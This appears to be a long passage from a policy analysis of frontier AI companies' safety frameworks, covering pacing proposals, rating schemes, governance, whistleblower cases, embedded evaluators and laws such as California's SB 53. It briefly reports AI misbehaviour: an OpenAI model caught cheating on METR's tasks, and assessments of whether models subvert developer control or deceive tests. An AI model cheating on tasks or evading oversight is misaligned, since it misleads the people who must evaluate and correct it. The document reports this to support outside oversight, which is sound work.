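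| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days before superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | 126 days before superintelligence |

Lifland's figures are medians. The six-week delay presumably achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have used in November. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger than in his model.

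A waiting period does more because it applies again with each new model. But Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI progress might accelerate, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent confirmation.

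Amodei suggested in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, even the 60-day wait he wants in law would provide about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it "very nearly" left him speechless. He compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to about 85.

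This criticism is fair if the only aim is to postpone dangerous models, but a company could also do useful work in that time. If Anthropic's engineers close a serious security gap during the six weeks, the delay will have been worth more than two or three days. Lifland also sees some value in practising the technique before it is needed on a larger scale.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, as a company would if it feared losing ground to its rivals. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the voluntary steps. This suggests that investors expected the delay to cost the company very little, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

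### Could companies share a limit based on perplexity?

Companies can share a limit on AI models only if they measure those models the same way. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that Jakub Pachocki had proposed using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before.

If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call *loss*. They can measure it after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

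Pachocki wants each developer to commit not to build AI above a certain level of general ability until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. This is a scaling policy with a shared threshold. Because the threshold would be based on general ability, companies would not first have to agree on which dangerous skills to test.

OpenAI also published its own measurements of pretraining loss, even though they give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code that OpenAI wrote for its own use and kept out of the training data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the old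 rate but takes less than eight months at the new one. Companies could therefore reach a limit that seemed far off when they set it before they have agreed on how to monitor the models.

OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with proof of sufficient safeguards required before each increase. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the first limit or the evidence a company would need to pass.

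In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is accurate for now, since no one can be held to a limit without a number. But OpenAI has at least suggested what the number should measure, which most calls for shared standards don't do.

Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, partly because it does not capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

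*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same. It would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, while they waited for permission to do more pretraining.

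Companies could also cheat to stay within a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a very capable model could manage without the letter Z. It would predict terribly wherever a Z appeared, so its perplexity would look poor, but it could still do nearly everything else. Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity is harder to manipulate than a safety case, because it is at least a definite number.

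Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies. OpenAI measures its models on its own private code, and a rival can't repeat the test without seeing that code. Anthropic could report a lower loss on different text without having a better model. Companies would need a common test set that none of them could train on, and someone independent to run it.

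Larsen and colleagues conclude that even a simple version, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for a few months, would be worthwhile but weaker than other ways to slow development. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. This would also restrict work on reinforcement learning and better algorithms, which a perplexity limit would not.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other measures: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first two relate more directly to the danger that worries both companies, AI improving itself faster than people can follow. But they take more judgement to calculate. For example, two honest companies could easily disagree about whether an engineer who approves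 an agent's plan in ten seconds is still doing the research.

### Anthropic's framework on pace

Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the pace of development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company set the January deadline in its 19 October roadmap and promised to explain why if it decides not to publish. The roadmap suggests that rules to stop companies from deploying dangerous models may also need to cover the speed of research. Critics of scaling policies made a similar point in 2023.

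Anthropic's framework would be more useful if it specified which limits the company would accept alone, which it would accept only if others did, and what evidence about the others would be enough. Its current clauses depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors without defining either term, so a company that wanted Anthropic to slow down with it couldn't tell from the policy what it would have to prove.

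## How can the frameworks be compared?

Companies do not yet share a standard, so anyone who wants to know which of them has promised the most has to compare documents that differ in terms, thresholds and detail. Some researchers list what each framework contains, and others grade how good it is. Neither method makes it easy to see what a company must do at a particular moment, such as when it discovers partway through training that a model can hack well. A better way to find out is to take one such model and look up each company's rules for it.

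### Listing the elements

In December 2025 METR checked twelve frameworks for nine elements, and quoted the passages it relied on so that readers could check its judgements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document. Nine describe when or how often they will test their models, but only seven intend to draw out a model's full abilities when they do. METR doesn't publish totals for each company, but adding up its results gives these:

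| Elements present, out of nine | Companies |
|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 |
| 8 | Amazon |
| 7 | Magic |
| 6 | xAI |
| 5 | Naver, NVIDIA |
| 4 | Cohere |

The totals show which documents are thinnest but can't distinguish between the six companies at the top. Low totals also need careful interpretation. Cohere's is low partly because its framework has a different purpose, covering harms such as malware and illegal discrimination as well as severe ones.

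A bigger problem is that a count gives every version of an element equal weight. Anthropic and G42 both have a threshold for biological weapons, for example. Anthropic's covers a model that significantly helps people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, while G42's covers a model that enables someone with only introductory biology experience. A model that could guide a chemistry graduate but not a beginner would cross Anthropic's threshold and probably stay below G42's.

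A single word can also determine whether a company is committed to an element of its framework. METR credits xAI with capability thresholds, but the passage it quotes describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". xAI would keep that credit even if it never used any of them, just as NVIDIA gets credit for its vague mention of pausing.

METR credits Anthropic with promising to pause training, but this is also out of date now, because METR read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and the promise has since been removed.

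### Grading the quality

SaferAI is a nonprofit whose founder, Siméon Campos, argued in 2023 that scaling policies skip the first steps of ordinary risk management. Its scoring system follows from that argument. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, adapted principles from other high-risk industries into 65 weighted criteria and applied them to twelve frameworks. The criteria cover four dimensions:

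- **Risk identification:** does the company look for dangers it hasn't already listed, and work out how each could lead to harm?
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** does it state how much risk it accepts, and turn that into something it can measure?
- **Risk treatment:** does it control access to the model, protect it in use, and show that the protections work?
- **Risk governance:** who is responsible, who checks them, and what does the company disclose?

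The second dimension depends on pairs of measurements. A *key risk indicator* tracks how dangerous a model has become, and a *key control indicator* tracks how well the protections work. To use invented numbers, a company might decide that once a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, its filters must stop 99% of expert attempts at misuse. Both halves of this if-then commitment are measured, so it is much harder to argue about afterwards.

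In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in the first round, in October 2024. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026. A score of 35% means that a framework earned about a third of the available points under a demanding standard, not that the company has dealt with about a third of the danger.

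A grading rubric that Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung published in 2024 puts more weight on whether a company will follow its framework. It has seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. Some criteria cover whether the rules would work if the company followed them, while others cover whether the company is likely to follow them and whether outsiders could tell. The researchers suggested applying the rubric through surveys, audits or a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, see each other's reasons and then grade again. Their work offers a grading method more than results, but compliance is worth grading because a reader can't judge it from the text of a framework.

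The most recent large comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies in six areas. One area covers safety frameworks, and the others cover topics such as current harms and whistleblowing. Each expert graded only the areas that suited their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.

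Anthropic scored highest overall with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The letter grades exaggerate some of the gaps because the Institute appears to round down. Anthropic got a C+ and missed a B- by 0.04. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and has a C in the results table, but a C+ in the text beside it.

For comparing frameworks, the grades for that one area are more useful than the overall ones:

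| Company | Elements (2025) | Framework grade (2026) | What reviewers liked | What they criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | B- | The most detailed thresholds and threat models; outside review of risk reports | Retreat from the promise to pause |
| OpenAI | 9 | C+ | Broad risk assessment, credited in a separate area | Leaders can override the safety advisers; requirements can change with rivals' behaviour |
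| Google DeepMind | 9 | C | Security levels matched to each threshold | Unclear who decides; no audit |
| Meta | 9 | C- | Strong threat modelling | Undisclosed thresholds; no board power over deployment |
| xAI | 6 | D | Some useful thresholds | Nobody with defined authority to act on them |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published frameworks, but each still earned a D-, partly for having a dedicated safety team. They scored just below xAI, which has published a framework.

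The Institute's reviewers did all the grading themselves, but they used SaferAI's four dimensions and evidence, so their results don't independently confirm SaferAI's. If SaferAI's criteria omit something important, the Institute's reviewers may well miss it too.

### Why do the graders disagree?

OpenAI offers the clearest comparison because METR and the Institute's reviewers read the same version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework has all nine of METR's elements, but the reviewers gave it only a C+. Much of the difference comes from governance. METR asks whether a company intends to have some oversight, and OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. The reviewers asked who has the final say when the advisers and the company's leaders disagree, and at OpenAI the leaders do.

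METR and one of the Institute's reviewers disagree about Google DeepMind's commitment to pausing. METR found a condition for halting development in version 3.0 of the company's framework, while the reviewer concluded that the company had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments. The Institute's reviewers had version 3.1, but the condition is similar in both versions. METR checked whether a condition exists, while the reviewer judged how much of the earlier commitment remains. Both descriptions are fair because the condition is real but easy to satisfy.

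Meta's result depends on which danger a reviewer looks at. Meta uses scores on a simple set of challenges to decide whether a model needs harder tests for cyberattacks, but it discloses no such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The word "scaling" in a framework's title also doesn't show whether a company has promised to stop. Meta published a new document called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026, and the Institute's reviewers found that the company had backslid on its pause commitments.

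SaferAI rated Meta above Google DeepMind in 2025, but the Institute rated Google DeepMind higher in 2026. I wouldn't give this difference much weight, because SaferAI's scores were two percentage points apart and both companies have since published new versions of their frameworks.

Different weights alone can produce a disagreement of that size. Suppose a framework deserves 80% for identifying risks and 20% for governance. A grader who weights the two equally gives it 50%. A grader who thinks governance matters three times as much gives it (80 + 3 × 20) / 4, or 35%, even though both graders read the document the same way. SaferAI fixes its weights in advance, so its scores are at least consistent across companies. The Institute leaves the weights to its experts and keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't work out how much Anthropic lost for dropping its promise. One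 reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic still got the highest grade.

### Can a vague threshold get a good grade?

A framework with imprecise thresholds can still score well, because graders also reward detail and coverage. The Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, but still ranks its framework first. It also counts Google DeepMind's new coverage of misalignment as progress, although that coverage includes the stealth threshold that a GovAI reviewer called notably vague.

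xAI has the opposite problem. It set numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, which is what critics have asked for since 2023. But it has no procedure that connects a breach of a threshold to a decision about deployment, and the Institute's reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They were right to give this a low grade. A precise number is useful only if somebody has to do something when a model reaches it.

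Even where companies use numbers, they often measure different things. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI is concerned with events that cause more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" in two ways. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses the term for the most extreme harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. Its separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*, dated March 2026, covers its legal obligations and sets a threshold that includes a single incident killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. OpenAI likewise warns that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from its legal document. A grader who reads only one of a company's documents can therefore misunderstand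 what the company covers.

### What the grades leave out

The graders mostly read what companies have written about themselves, and the Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful. It sent a survey to fill some of the gaps, but only five of the nine companies answered. It can't assess how well a company protects its model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. That is a serious omission, since many of the rules about training depend on the security of those weights.

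The Institute does examine some conduct in a separate area on risk assessment, where one finding is more informative than a grade. OpenAI disclosed that some external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its external tests relate to internal use, so OpenAI drew this criticism partly because it disclosed more than its rivals.

Some indicators also reflect the Institute's own views. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and another whether the company answered the Institute's survey. Both affect the overall score but not the grade for frameworks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves.

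Ratings also go out of date quickly. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and graded version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic had replaced eight days earlier. Anthropic put five versions into effect between 24 February and 8 July, while the Institute publishes its index twice a year. OpenAI kept the same framework throughout, but the Hugging Face incident, the restrictions on Astra and the new rules for training came after the Institute's deadline.

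### Would a shared list of skills help?

Many of these difficulties arise because each company invents its own thresholds. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025), who was at Apollo Research, proposes more detailed policies built on a common list. Pistillo sorts the criticisms of existing frameworks into three groups: they are too vague, they cover too little, and outsiders can't verify them. One test of vagueness is whether "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on a threshold, as the British government's 2023 guidance recommended. OpenAI's first framework fails this test because one of its weapons thresholds depended on "meaningfully improved assistance", and reasonable people could differ about what that means.

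Pistillo wants companies to replace their own thresholds with standard *precursory capabilities*, the component skills a model needs before it can do something with a large impact. National or international standards bodies would list these capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could seek early agreement among companies. Companies would also make safety cases at set milestones and use what they learn to revise their safeguards and the policy.

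For cyberattacks, the list of skills might include finding a flaw, writing a working attack, moving from one machine to another, and avoiding detection. If one company tightened its security once a model had two of these skills and another waited for all four, an outsider could see that the first was more cautious. At present, an outsider first has to work out whether "automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets" and "cyber uplift" describe the same level of capability.

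A shared list would be an imperfect test of danger, because a model might have all four skills and still be unable to combine them, or might do serious damage in a way that nobody had listed. Standards bodies are also slow, and some of the skills could be common by the time a list was agreed. So a shared list would work better for early warnings than for the final decision about whether a model is safe. But even a rough list would let graders spend less time matching one company's thresholds to another's and more time comparing what companies do when a model reaches them.

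### One model at three stages

Suppose that halfway through training, a model becomes able to carry out a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended company without human help, but can't yet break into the best-protected systems. It would be at OpenAI's High level but below Critical, and presumably at Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the Future of Life Institute reports that the company's compliance framework has two tiers for them, one for meaningful assistance and one for fully autonomous operations. The model would reach at least the first.

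The company also has to notice. None of the three frameworks sets a fixed date for a full test in the middle of a training run, so we assume that the company's researchers happened to run one.

In the table, a *duty* is something the company has said it must do, and a *stated intention* is a plan or practice it hasn't made a firm rule. *Silence* means no rule applies to this danger at this stage.

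| Before... | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues | Duty: "appropriate security controls" during development | Duty: adequate security for further development, with level 2+ recommended | Silence: no cyber threshold in the scaling policy, and the compliance framework mainly covers released models |
| Staff use it | Duty for large-scale use: safeguards against the model itself. Stated intention for other use: a review before internal deployment | Duty: adequate security. Safeguards against misuse expressly not required | Stated intention: some internal uses "may also be subject to these processes" |
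| Release | Duty: no deployment until the risks "are sufficiently minimized" | Duty: safeguards against misuse, and a safety case reviewed before launch | Duty, under the compliance framework only: a safety argument for the tier reached |

The OpenAI column is based on version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, except for the review before internal deployment, which comes from OpenAI's November 2026 account of how it manages risk. I have marked that review as a stated intention because OpenAI could change the practice without amending its framework. If OpenAI has moved the review into a rewritten framework, it should be marked "duty".

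Counting duties, like counting METR's elements, is a poor way to compare the frameworks. It would put OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead even where their duties may make little practical difference. In the first row, both must have good enough security, but a company that already has it can keep training without a break. Anthropic has no such duty for cyberattacks, but it has promised to keep its ASL-3 security because of weapons risks, and a model this capable would very likely need that security anyway. All three companies would therefore probably keep training.

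The difference matters in practice if the model improves enough to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. OpenAI classes this capability as Critical, which requires it to have safeguards during development and to halt development until it has specified them. Google DeepMind has only one critical level for cyberattacks, so its rules for this danger would not change. Anthropic's compliance framework has a second tier, but it still applies mainly to models that outsiders can use. Of the three companies, only OpenAI has hacking rules that could stop a training run that already has good security.

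For the original model, the documents differ most on staff use. OpenAI must protect itself against the model before large numbers of staff rely on it. Google DeepMind's exemption for internal use would apply unless the model also reached one of the company's thresholds for AI research or stealth. The model might well reach one, because a very good hacker is usually a very good programmer, but Google would have to make that separate finding first.

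Anthropic's position is harder to classify. Its compliance framework covers only some internal uses, and the company describes its processes for others as still "in development". However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on a review before internal deployment. The section is part of the company's analysis of misaligned models, so it concerns what the model might do by itself more than what an employee might do with it. Anthropic therefore seems to conduct a review that its scaling policy doesn't require.

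By the time of release, all three companies must deal with the danger, and they differ mainly in who decides and which exceptions apply. OpenAI's leaders can overrule their advisers or use the exception that applies when rivals are careless, while Google DeepMind leaves the safety case to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". Under Anthropic's compliance framework, whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the scale and probability of harm, with no fixed limit on either.

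A company may still act on a risk where the table has a blank. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for under $50 a run. The Future of Life Institute lists it among the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic restricted Mythos even though its scaling policy had no threshold for hacking, so anyone who had read only that policy would have predicted the wrong outcome. But releasing the model to everyone would not have broken any cybersecurity rule in the policy.

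## Who can hold a company to its framework?

A rule in a framework protects people only if somebody can notice a breach and make the company correct it. Most of the people who could notice a breach work for the company. Until recently, nearly everyone who could act on one did too, but by late 2026 outside assessors, regulators and the US government all had some influence.

### Who can overrule whom

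At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes most decisions about whether a model is safe enough, and the directors mainly learn of them later.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a model's risk is acceptable? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, usually after advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
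| Whose approval do they need? | The board's and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's, but only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on high risk from rivals | Nobody's, though the board can reverse a decision |
| Who else hears about it? | The board and the Trust, afterwards | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports |
| Who can order an outside review? | The Trust, for any Risk Report | OpenAI itself, which "may" ask outside experts for advice |

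Anthropic's Trust is the more unusual of these bodies because its members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic gave it the power to eventually choose a majority of the directors. But according to the company's 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the Trust's consent.

Either board could also replace its chief executive, but that is a drastic way to stop one release. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, in a dispute about his candour rather than a safety framework, and reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. After that episode, directors may hesitate to overrule a popular chief executive over a disputed test result.

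A company may find it easier to change its framework than to break it. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's scaling policy. OpenAI's legal department is in charge of changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to comply with the law. Staff present important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is a weaker requirement than approval. OpenAI then has 30 days to publish the changes and its reasons.

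### Can staff report a breach?

Employees often see a problem long before any director does. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* has a separate procedure for AI safety concerns and bans retaliation against people who speak up in good faith. OpenAI has run an anonymous hotline since April 2024, and tells staff they have the right to report to government agencies, including California's Attorney General. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) calls the latest version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, was still campaigning for companies to publish such policies at all, so there were few to compare it with.

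Anthropic also promises to take anonymous reports from staff about breaches of its policy. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, goes further by requiring the largest developers to have an anonymous channel and to pass the reports to their directors every quarter. It also forbids retaliation against employees who take a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority to deal with it, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks.

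That list does not include outside safety groups, which matters because people in these jobs regularly talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases, and Balesni had worked on alignment tests and on the incident.

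According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't describe what the researchers had done. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company answered their public letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

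The researchers dispute this. Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source of a leak to the press and say they acted within the working norms of the time. They also feared that OpenAI might retreat from its promise to give outside evaluators access. The company told NPR that it had not abandoned the commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

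Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and some material in a hacking investigation is dangerous to share. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its staff need to know what they may tell an outside investigator. Korbak and colleagues write that their former colleagues are now "left guessing where the line is". An engineer who isn't sure will probably say less, and the investigator may never learn what was left out.

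### What outside assessors could do before the autumn of 2026

Outside assessors don't rely on the company for promotion, but they do need its permission to examine its models. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. METR still reported that it had caught Sol cheating on its tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI therefore allowed at least one embarrassing result to be published, but readers couldn't tell whether it had blocked anything else.

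METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a wider exercise in which participating companies gave METR access to their best internal models and to unpublished information on how they used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which confidential information could go into the public one. METR designed the exercise to follow companies over time instead of waiting for a model release, which suits dangers that arise during internal use.

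Anthropic's outside reviewers see a nearly complete Risk Report, so the company can't easily use redactions to hide a bad argument from them. But the reviewers start from what Anthropic has written, so even a careful reading won't reveal an incident that staff left out.

### The embedded evaluators at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators can look at the records behind a report. Anthropic promised them access like an employee's, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September 2026. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later, recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious problems. It also recommended that the assessments cover how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

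OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anybody would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers to question |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
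| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks on site, with a handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Its own researchers and analysis software inside OpenAI |

These assessors see much more than someone who tests a model through a website. Apollo, for example, can check whether training rewarded a model for undermining its developers, which no one could see directly by testing the finished product. METR sets its own priorities within the run it is studying.

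The publication rules are detailed for the two groups that have described them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to a thread quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, if an engineer says the team ignored an alarm, Apollo has to find the alarm in the logs or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

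Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a tighter restriction. Transluce will test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish any results about such models. The public therefore won't learn what the pilot finds about models at this stage, which caused the most trouble in 2026. The Safety and Security Committee will get the full results, so directors will at least have evidence that didn't come from the company's managers.

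Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, but nothing in the terms it published lets it stop a training run or a release.

Under the conflict-of-interest rules, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and can screen them for conflicts and security. Its protocols also include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually limit how soon an assessor can go to work for the company it assessed. Goodfire is a harder case because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire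 for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, though a company that might receive another such offer isn't in the same position as a nonprofit.

None of this amounts to the access Altman promised. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. By 4 December Apollo was also complaining. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz is glad the pilots exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to hold them, but thinks the company may be retreating from its pledge. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether it is.

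Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that embedded evaluations might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. Evaluators' access is already in dispute, and it is too early to know whether companies will ignore what they find.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. The law also bars companies from knowingly misleading the public about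 whether they follow their frameworks.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the strictest rules cover, and a trivial share for the largest. A lawsuit would still harm the company in other ways, because it would have to explain itself under oath and its critics would have a finding to cite.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under its AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began to apply in August 2026. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework, divide each serious risk into measurable tiers and report to the EU's AI Office. A company that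 doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state's.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but they have only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

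### Which document does OpenAI have to follow?

Because of these laws, some companies now have two frameworks. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements, but it names the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under California law.

The Frontier Governance Framework and the older document describe similar dangers. For example, the newer document's Tier 3 for cyberattacks closely matches the older one's Critical level. But in the newer document, OpenAI promises only not to *deploy* a model whose remaining risk is too high, and the older rule about halting development is gone. The newer document applies to models OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight.

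So OpenAI's strongest promise about training is missing from the document it has named as its legal framework. A court might still hold OpenAI to both documents, since OpenAI states that together they describe its practices, or it might decide that breaking a public promise had misled people. But a regulator would have a simpler case if the halting rule were in the legal framework.

### Is SB 53 working?

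*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the main early assessment of SB 53, from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to get evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government bodies then check the companies' claims. The paper favors this approach over fixing detailed rules while the technology changes so fast, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

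California has developed the trust side of its approach further than the verification side. According to Singer and colleagues, the state still has to strengthen the organisations that test and assess models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, prepare for AI that automates AI research, and decide how detailed a framework must be. A year earlier, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group ARI, had made this criticism more bluntly. It objected that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

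The Attorney General also can't easily tighten the rules. FPF's *California’s SB 53* explains that earlier drafts gave the office power to update the law's definitions. In the final version, the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Washington's voluntary and binding measures

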